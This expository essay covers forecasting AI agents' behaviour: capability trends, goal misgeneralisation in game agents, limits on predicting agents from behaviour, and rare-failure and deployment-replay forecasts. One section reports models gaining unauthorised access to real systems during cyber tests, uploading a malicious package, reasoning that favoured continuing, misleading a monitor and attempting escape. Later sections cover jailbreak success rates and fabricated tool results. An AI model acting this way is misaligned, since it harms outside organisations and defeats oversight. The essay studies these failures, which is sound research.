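It would still have been hard to predict the score from the horizon. In Anthropic's results, GPT-6 Astra, which had a horizon of about a work week, scored about 21%, so it fell short of the professional on about four projects out of five. Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high. Employers may also be stricter than clients. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested Fable 5.2, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

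### Is the trend a law of the systems?

A tide table can use the calendar because the positions of the moon and sun depend on the date, but an agent whose weights and tools stay the same will have about the same horizon next year. The date stands in for things that have grown over time, such as spending on computing power, the number of researchers, and algorithmic progress (better training methods). Mill's forecaster who thinks that age makes people cautious is in the same position. The correlation between date and horizon is real, and it lasts as long as these causes keep rising together.

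If every AI company closed tomorrow, the horizon would stop growing at once, but GPT-5 would still fail more often on long tasks than on short ones. The growth is best understood as an empirical law about an industry, which holds only under certain economic, political and technical conditions. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions research on how much the growth of capabilities would slow if computing power grew more slowly, which forecasters will need to know if investment falls.

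A law about an industry can still support good predictions. Mill expected large populations to behave more predictably than one person, and the trend has a similar advantage. It tracks the best agent from any company, so one company's failed training run hardly affects it if a rival succeeds. But only a few companies build leading models, and they depend on many of the same suppliers and investors, so a shortage of chips or money could slow them all.

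The trend also depends on what companies choose to release. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, since it measures mostly public ones and skips some of those. If developers kept their best agents for internal use, the public horizon could level off while the internal one continued to rise. A forecaster has to choose which to predict, because a business planning how to use agents next year needs the public trend, while a government worried about dangerous abilities needs the internal one.

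Unlike a tide table, a forecast of this trend can change what it predicts, because the people who produce the trend read it. Chip makers planned for decades around Moore's law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, and their plans helped to make it true. A forecast can also make itself less accurate. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety measures could catch up. If they did so because the trend alarmed them, the horizon would fall short of the forecast, but this would not show that the forecaster had misread the past.

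METR's study of Anthropic is probably the best available evidence on whether the conditions the trend depends on will hold for the next year or so. It found no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress within 12 months. METR was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

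## What an agent does in a new environment

A time horizon gives the chance that an agent will complete a task of a given length, but not what the agent will do in an environment where nobody has tested it. To predict that, people usually infer the agent's goal and assume that the agent will keep pursuing it. We routinely predict other people this way, and it works well, but it is less reliable for learned agents because several goals may fit everything an agent has done so far.

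### Predicting from goals and beliefs

The economist Herbert Simon argued in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) that one can often predict how an adaptive system will behave from its goal and surroundings, with little knowledge of its internal workings. An adaptive system adjusts its behaviour to its surroundings to reach a goal. Simon's example was an ant walking home across a beach. The ant turns often because pebbles and ridges are in its way, so someone with a map of the beach could sketch its path without knowing any ant anatomy. The internal workings start to matter when a system reaches the limits of what it can do. A driver can treat a bridge as a level surface in normal use, for example, and its materials matter only when the load is too heavy.

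The philosopher Daniel Dennett called a similar method the intentional stance, which is also the title of his 1987 book. The forecaster treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. The forecaster then expects it to do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Someone playing against a chess computer can't follow its calculations, but can be fairly sure that it will take an undefended queen. The method is a form of coarse-graining because it ignores everything about the system except its goals and beliefs. It does not require the machine to contain anything that resembles a human belief.

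*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate what bears might do as the climate changes. But the bear may actually be responding to the short days, or to the lack of food itself. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in an ordinary winter, so records of ordinary winters cannot show which is right. In a warm winter with plenty of food, they do not all predict the same behaviour.

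### Agents that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a deliberate test of this situation in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A program generated widely varying levels, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

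This is known as goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. In an ordinary failure of ability, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or acts at random. Someone who had watched the agent only in training would have had good evidence that it could finish a level, but no evidence about whether its goal was to get the coin.

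Even in the new levels, the agent's success rate is misleading on its own. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that repeated the experiment, reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels when the coin could be anywhere. A baseline agent that ignored coins still got 55.50% of them by running into them. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

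"Run to the end of the level" could still mean heading for the end wall or just moving right. To find out which the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. So the rule "move right" predicted its behaviour better than "go to the wall" did.

The training method used two components, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead, and the result for the critic was different. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have expected the agent to stay at the wall. A learned agent may therefore not have a single goal that all its parts serve.

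Agents went for the coin much more often when it lay in a random place in only 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. But in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues found that the mouse kept using the top right corner as a guide unless cheese had appeared over quite a large area in training. The amount of variety an agent needs in training seems to depend on the game, so the CoinRun results would have been a poor basis for predicting what the mouse would do.

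The mistaken goal an agent learns can also be a useful step towards the right one. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are easier to recognise than the real one, or that they reach more often. A forecaster can use this to decide what kind of mistake to look for, but can seldom predict from it which mistake will occur.

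### When the mouse goes for the cheese

One of the maze agents was partly predictable in mazes where its training had not determined what it should do. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

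Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the training area and the paths to the cheese and the corner separated at some point, which they called the decision square. They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = k₀ − k₁a − k₂b − k₃c

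p is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, and the k's are fitted constants. a is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner, b is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and c is the straight-line distance between those two squares. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger, so it was most likely to go for the cheese in mazes that resembled those it had trained on.

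On held-out mazes, the regression on the three distances correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time. The mouse reached it in 71.4% of them, so always predicting success would have been right that often. The regression made about 38% fewer errors than this baseline, but it was still wrong in more than one maze in six.

Some of the remaining errors probably can't be avoided, because the mouse chooses its moves partly at random and ran each maze only once. But the three features also miss something systematic, since using six distances instead of three raised the accuracy to 84.1%. The extra distances were closely related to the first three, and the regression gave some of them weights with the opposite sign from the one expected. For example, more steps between the cheese and the corner seemed to make the mouse more likely to get the cheese. The researchers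 could find no plausible mechanism for this and left the extra distances out, which made the formula easier to believe but less accurate for forecasting.

Even among these three, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is a doubtful predictor. In an earlier blog post, two of the researchers, Peli and Alex, report that they could drop it without losing accuracy on a second batch of 10,000 runs. When the team fitted the formula to 13 mouse networks, each trained with a different-sized cheese area, the other two distances lowered the chance of getting the cheese in every network. The straight-line distance had no effect on that chance in three networks and raised it in another.

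The doubt matters because a simple goal can't easily explain why straight-line distance would affect the mouse. A mouse that wanted to reach cheese sooner would care how many steps away the cheese was, not how close it was through a wall. Peli and Alex think several competing impulses, each strongest in situations like those in training, describe the mouse better than one fixed goal does. They admit that a cleverly chosen goal might still fit. A reader of the post replied that the network was too weak to show how smarter agents decide, and predicted that "seeks cheese" would describe agents better as they got better at finding cheese. These experiments can't settle that disagreement because they all used weak agents.

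Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network and found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer, whose values tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing these values with ones from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the new values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. By changing just one of the layer's 32,768 values, the researchers could often send the mouse to a place of their choice. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so they had not found everything that makes the mouse seek cheese. But partial knowledge of the causes let them predict the effect of changes inside the network, which no formula based on distances could do.

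### Predicting preferences from training

The maze regression needs past runs of the agent in mazes of the new kind. A developer would rather predict an agent's goals from its training alone. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tried to do this for agents that learned to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Some agents trained on one goal, such as a red cross, and others trained on two in sequence, such as a red cross and then a black ring. Brown and Young ran each agent 100 times in each of 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects.

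Brown and Young first tested whether the agents had consistent preferences. Training did not require this, because the agents never had to choose between two rewarded objects. The test gives each object a score and assumes that the chance of an agent picking A over B depends only on the difference between their scores, through the same logistic curve for every pair. An agent that picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time should then pick A over C 90% of the time. The agents' choices in the new environments were largely consistent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

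Brown and Young then predicted the preferences from the training history. Their method gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. The method simulates training by raising the values of the goal's features until the goal's total value reaches a target.

A simplified version shows how the order of training can matter. Suppose all features count equally and start at zero, and the target is 1. Training on a black cross gives "black" and "cross" 1/2 each. When the agent next trains on a red cross, that goal is already worth 1/2, so training adds only 1/4 each to "red" and "cross". The agent ends with 3/4 for "cross", 1/2 for "black" and 1/4 for "red". It would choose a black ring over a red ring, though its latest training rewarded red. If the two stages were reversed, it would choose the red ring.

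Real agents showed all these effects. They kept valuing features from the first stage, valued repeated features more, and learned less about a new feature when it came with a familiar one. The full method also lets some features count more than others and training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. It has 57 constants, which Brown and Young fitted once for all 298 agents, while a single agent's network has 4.8 million parameters.

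The full method predicted the agents' choices better than every simpler version Brown and Young tried. It also worked on agents trained in two stages when Brown and Young had fitted its constants only to agents trained in one. This is good evidence that the rule describes something about how these agents learn. But a version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so the order effects are real but explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

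The constants themselves may not carry over to other agents. In Brown and Young's experiments, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. But in an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Both teams trained image-processing networks in mazes with the same kind of reinforcement learning. If the result can reverse between such similar set-ups, a forecaster has little reason to expect any particular ranking of features in a robot or a language model. Brown and Young tested only one network design, used only mazes, and make no claim beyond them.

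### What behaviour alone can establish

In CoinRun, observers did not know the agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues show that even observers who know an agent's goal might be unable to predict its choice, because the choice also depends on what the agent expects each action to cause. Their result concerns an agent that acts as if it has a world model, a representation of how actions lead to outcomes. They express the world model as a set of equations in which each variable depends on other variables and on hidden factors. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to this model, where utility measures how good an outcome is on a scale from 0 to 1.

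An agent is grounded in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision there:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

Here V stands for all the variables in the environment, P_d for their actual probabilities when the agent takes decision d, and P̂_d for the probabilities in the agent's model. The assumption is generous, since it means the agent has learned all it could from its training environment. The observer also knows all these probabilities. The environment then changes in a known way, and the observer has to predict the agent's choice.

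An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because another is better under every world model that fits the evidence. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. When there are only two decisions, the definitions are equivalent.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can observe. Their blood pressure is at one of two levels, also labelled 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. The hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which puts their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows what happens to each type of patient without the second drug, and what two possible world models imply about patients who take it.

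| Patient type | Pressure without drug | Outcome without drug: treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Model A with drug: treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Model B with drug: treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average outcome | | 2/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 |

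The two models make the same predictions when the second drug isn't used, so no record of the AI's past decisions, however long, is enough to tell which model it has. With either model, the AI prefers treatment 1 before the second drug is introduced. Once the drug fixes blood pressure at level 1, an AI with model A still prefers treatment 1, by 4/5 to 1/5, but an AI with model B prefers treatment 0, by 4/5 to 2/5.

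The models agree about patients of types 1 and 4, who had this blood pressure already. They disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has ever seen with it. The amount of disagreement that the evidence allows therefore depends on how many such patients there are, and Theorem 1 makes this exact. Let z be the value that the change imposes, here blood pressure at level 1, and c whatever the agent can see about the particular case. Among past cases in which the agent took decision d, let q be the share in which z held, r the share in which both c and z held, and m the average utility in the cases where both held. The lowest expected utility that decision d could have in any world model that fits the evidence is

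low(d) = rm / (r + 1 − q)

and the highest that another decision d′ could have is

high(d′) = (r′m′ + 1 − q′) / (r′ + 1 − q′)

Here q′, r′ and m′ are the same quantities for d′. The term 1 − q is the share of past cases in which the variable had some other value. The low estimate assumes that all these cases would turn out badly after the change, and the high estimate that they would all turn out well. By Theorem 1, the agent is weakly predictable if and only if low(d) is greater than high(d′) for some pair of decisions d and d′. The observer can then rule out d′.

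The medical AI receives no information about the individual patient, so r equals q and both denominators are 1. Under treatment 1, two fifths of patients had blood pressure at level 1 and did well, so the expected utility of treatment 1 after the change could be as low as 0.4 or, if the other three fifths are added, as high as 1. For treatment 0, the range is 0.2 to 0.8. The lowest value for treatment 1 minus the highest for treatment 0 is -0.4, and the lowest for treatment 0 minus the highest for treatment 1 is -0.8. Neither difference is positive, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

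Suppose that 80% of patients had blood pressure at level 1 without the drug, and that treatments 1 and 0 still succeeded with all and half of these patients respectively. Treatment 1 would then have an expected utility of at least 0.8, and treatment 0 at most 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The observer could rule out treatment 0 without knowing anything else about the AI's world model. With these success rates, the observer could do so whenever more than two thirds of patients had blood pressure at level 1 without the drug. If the success rates differed by only 10 percentage points, that share would have to exceed 91%.

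This result quantifies Mill's warning about carrying a law outside the circumstances of the original observations. An observer can reliably predict behavior in a new environment to the extent that the old one already contained it, and a little beyond that when the difference between the options is large. The theorem also covers CoinRun, if we treat going for the coin and running to the end as two possible decisions. When the coin was never in the middle of a level during training, q is zero for both decisions, and either could have any expected utility from 0 to 1.

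But the theorem is about the worst case, so it limits what anyone can guarantee from one agent's past behaviour without showing that a forecast will usually be wrong. When 2% of levels had coins in random places, the lowest value for going for the coin was still at most 0.02 and the highest for running past it at least 0.98, so an observer couldn't have ruled anything out. Yet the agents did start going for the coin. Real agents don't acquire world models at random from all those that fit the evidence, and Brown and Young could predict many choices by studying how similar agents had learned, though they had to test some of those agents in the new environments.

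### Assumptions that narrow or widen the limits

Observing the agent in more environments narrows the range. If an agent is grounded in several environments, the observer can use the best estimate from any of them. Suppose the hospital plans to fix both blood pressure and diet, and only 20% of past patients had the right combination. If an earlier trial fixed diet alone, and 40% of its patients had the right blood pressure, the observer can use the 40% figure instead.

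Some knowledge of causes also helps. Suppose the observer knew that, in the AI's world model, no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the outcome. The patients who already had blood pressure at level 1 would then be representative of everyone, so their results, 1 under treatment 1 and 1/2 under treatment 0, would be the expected utilities after the change, and the AI would choose treatment 1. This is a strong assumption, because it excludes both models in the table. Bellot and colleagues use a weaker one, that hidden factors don't matter once one accounts for another observed variable, and it still gives a narrower range than behaviour alone.

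If the AI learns that something will alter patients' blood pressure but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the past data look like (Theorem 3). Knowing the new distribution of blood pressure helps somewhat. For an older population in which 90% of patients have blood pressure at level 1, Bellot and colleagues calculate that treatment 1 could be worse than treatment 0 by at most about 0.55, compared with a limit of 1 without that information. Their formula for this case may miss some predictable choices because the limit it gives is valid but not always the tightest possible.

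The range widens if the agent falls short of the ideal. An agent with imprecise judgement might reject an option only when another is better by more than λ. To rule out d′, the observer then has to show that low(d) exceeds high(d′) by more than λ. In the example with 80% of patients, the difference was 0.2, so an agent with λ = 0.25 might still choose treatment 0. If the agent's probabilities are also slightly wrong, the observer has to allow for every set of probabilities near the true ones. With an allowance of 0.1 in the original example, the possible disadvantage of treatment 1 grows from 0.4 to 0.55.

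The agent may also pursue a goal that is only close to the measured one, as the mouse and the coin agent did. Suppose a patient who is healthy by the hospital's measure has at least a 90% chance of being healthy by the AI's own standard. Treatment 1 could then be worse by up to 0.64 by the AI's standard. If the observer knows nothing about how the two standards are related, the limit rises to 1, and the AI's past behaviour gives no information about its choice after the change.

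Some of an agent's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in its familiar environment. Bellot and colleagues say that an agent regards a decision as fair if it believes the expected outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, such as the other sex. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with this belief, so nobody can show from behaviour alone that an agent regards its decision as unfair. These limits apply to observers who see only the agent's decisions and their results. Someone who can look inside the agent, as Mini and colleagues did with the mouse, may learn more.

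### Models that called the real internet a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which a model had to find text hidden on a fictional target. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and real systems installed it.

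The natural explanation, which uses the intentional stance, is that the models wanted to complete the exercise and believed that everything they could reach was part of it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) gave much the same account of the first three incidents to come to light. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. If this was why it attacked, we would expect it to stop when it had good evidence that its surroundings were real.

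Anthropic tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual pieces of the same evidence, without the rest of the task, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic now thinks the model was reckless about harm and that its reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. Anthropic also says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

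A forecaster who predicts an agent from its goals and beliefs works out the beliefs from the agent's evidence, separately from the goal. This can fail if the goal influences how the agent reads that evidence. The forecaster may then expect the agent to notice something that it will explain away.

The other models had different beliefs about their surroundings. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it later realised its mistake, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. Added clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed. A forecaster would therefore need to know which mistake a model was making to predict what would stop it.

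Mythos 5's stated belief also misled an automated monitor, which was itself a language model. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the incident when it had the agent's reasoning along with its actions, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning. One possible contributor is that many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumed it was in one would usually have been right. The assumption would then resemble the coin's position at the end of the level, which was reliable throughout training until the environment changed. Mythos 5 had used the same excuse in about 0.025% of training episodes, and in those cases it really was in a simulation.

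Tests before release did not predict the incidents. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within the permitted area. It has since built such tests, and their results depend so heavily on the scenario that expectations based on one may be wrong for another. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of one reconstruction and tried to escape its test environment in about 60% of runs of another. In a simplified version of an incident at another company, it never attacked the outside target.

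Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs of the first reconstruction, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might avoid such actions on the real internet, or they might mistake it for a simulation and take them anyway. Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems, because it is difficult to build a reconstruction realistic enough to show which they would do.

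## Rare failures among millions of uses

Tests before release can miss a failure because it is rare. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in ten million. A developer who tries 1,000 queries has a 99.99% chance of seeing no dangerous answers, but a hundred million queries from users will produce about ten. If the model passes all 1,000 tests, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, because a model that failed at that rate would still pass them all about one time in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten million would take about 30 million tests without a failure.

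A test that records only whether the model failed also discards information. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request nearly every time but occasionally give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A forecaster therefore needs to know how likely a harmful answer is, because a model that refuses once may still have a failure probability of one in a hundred or one in a million.

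### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, base their forecasts on these hidden probabilities. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest p, so they study how the highest values rise as the number of queries grows. They use Q(n), the value of p that one query in n exceeds, to forecast the highest p among n queries.

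They first convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They then take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the fraction of queries with a score above ψ, and a and b are fitted constants. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n and converting the score back into a probability gives a power law:

−ln Q(n) = C·n^(−s), with s = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

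The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. According to this theory, the highest values in large samples from many distributions follow one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel form, whose upper tail gives a straight line. They chose it by analogy with the scaling laws for pretraining loss, since searching more queries for the worst one is a little like training for longer. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee their formula, and the best evidence for the formula is the accuracy of its forecasts.

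Suppose, for example, that in a test set of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a p above 0.000001 and one in 1,000 has a p above 0.0001. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, as n rises from 100 to 1,000. Under the power law, it falls by a third of its value again with each further tenfold increase in n.

| n | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(n) | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.065 |

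The first two values are measurements and the rest are forecasts. The model would almost certainly have passed all 1,000 tests, but the worst of 100,000 queries should produce the unwanted output about once in 60 tries. The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the first value had been 0.00001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about 0.003, a sixth as high.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Some experiments concerned information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Others used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 for one measure. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line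 to the top ten. The table gives the typical factor by which each method was wrong in the experiments on dangerous substances.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the future queries | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one bad output | 19 | 330 |

The bell curve does badly because its shape depends mostly on ordinary queries, which reveal little about extreme ones. It also tended to err in the more dangerous direction, underestimating the highest p 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

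A typical error of a factor of 47 is still large, but 72% of the extreme-value forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, so much of the average error comes from a minority of bad misses. The error also depends heavily on which queries happen to make the top ten. For the share of queries above a threshold, averaging the forecasts from many test sets reduced the typical error from a factor of 6 to 2.4, but a developer with only one test set can't do this.

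In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one harmful answer in a fixed wording. Calculating this takes little compute, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained the key information, and their forecasts of the highest p were typically wrong by a factor of only 1.5. That approach requires many samples per query, though newer methods reduce the number. Angell and colleagues' method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, and Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, report a 30-fold reduction on a small model.

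The main condition for these forecasts, as Jones and colleagues state, is that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Their experiments varied only the number of queries. Real attackers adjust their queries in response to the model's answers, and users find new uses for a more capable model. Even a change of wording can matter. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. A test set with the right topics but unusual wording could therefore give a badly wrong forecast.

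Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately forecast the worst cases among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so both parts contained versions of the same 309 requests. This shows that the method works on new wordings of familiar requests, but they didn't test it on new requests.

Forecasts may also become less reliable as they extend further beyond the test set. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test set. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but a billion queries is a million times the size of a 1,000-query test set. The ten worst queries out of 1,000 may not be extreme enough for the straight line to hold that far.

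### Repeated attempts at the same question

A user who gets a refusal or a wrong answer can also ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, this is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100. But researchers who averaged over many questions found a much slower decline, which followed a power law:

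−ln(average success rate) ≈ a·k^(−b)

The pattern appeared when language models attempted mathematics problems and when attackers tried to get past a model's safety training, where each successful attack is a failure for the developer.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true. On each of 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. But p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varied enormously between questions. The few questions with a tiny p keep failing long after the others have succeeded, so they eventually account for most of the average failure rate. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of questions near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1),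 and that, under mild conditions, it follows that power law only if the density has this form.

For example, if p is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1). It is about 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000.

The explanation also shows when the power law should fail, because the law requires a long tail of harder and harder questions. Attackers got past the safety training of Llama 3 8B on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no such tail, and the average failure rate fell faster than any power law. Someone who had only the fitted curve would have had no reason to expect this exception. If instead a model could never answer some of the questions, its failure rate would level off at the share of those questions.

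A forecaster with few attempts per question can easily fit the wrong curve. Suppose the average failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.2. It falls from 95% at one attempt to 12% at ten, and a power law through those two points predicts 0.03% at 10,000 attempts. The true figure is 0.8%, over 30 times higher, because the second term starts small but shrinks much more slowly than the first. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) identify this problem in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They add that the points on such a curve are not independent evidence, because they all come from the same attempts. Some of the straight-line fits they tried predicted success rates above 100%.

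The paper's method estimates how p is distributed across questions and makes more attempts at the hardest ones. It predicted success rates on programming, mathematics and harmful requests better than the older methods did. The tests used records of 10,000 attempts per question, so the method remains untested for millions of attempts. It also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each refusal.

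The two kinds of forecast depend on opposite ends of the distribution of p. When many users each ask a different question once, the developer has to worry about the questions with the highest p. When someone repeats every question thousands of times, the number of harmful requests the model still withstands depends on the questions with the lowest p.

### Replaying past conversations

A developer can come closer to meeting the condition about future queries by testing with real ones. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers wrote about tests built from users' conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compared forecasts from such tests with what happened after release. The researchers cut off each past conversation after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next answer. Another language model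 then graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of answers with each kind was the forecast. After release, the same grader examined real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, which the researchers forecast from conversations with GPT-5.2. All figures are per 100,000 answers.

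| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Passing off a calculation as a search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

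OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. In 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, got 7 right.

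A simpler baseline, the assumption that rates would not change, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were closer to the actual rates than this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average score was no better. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed most, the replay forecasts were closer for 8. But this comparison favours the replays, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where the change was large, and nobody knows before release which rates will change most. The replays are more useful for warning of large changes than for predicting exact rates.

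Williams and colleagues registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then improved their method and registered a second set on 20 April 2026, several weeks after the release. The second set was still a fair held-out test, because they did not look at the outcomes until the next day. Neither set beat the assumption of no change.

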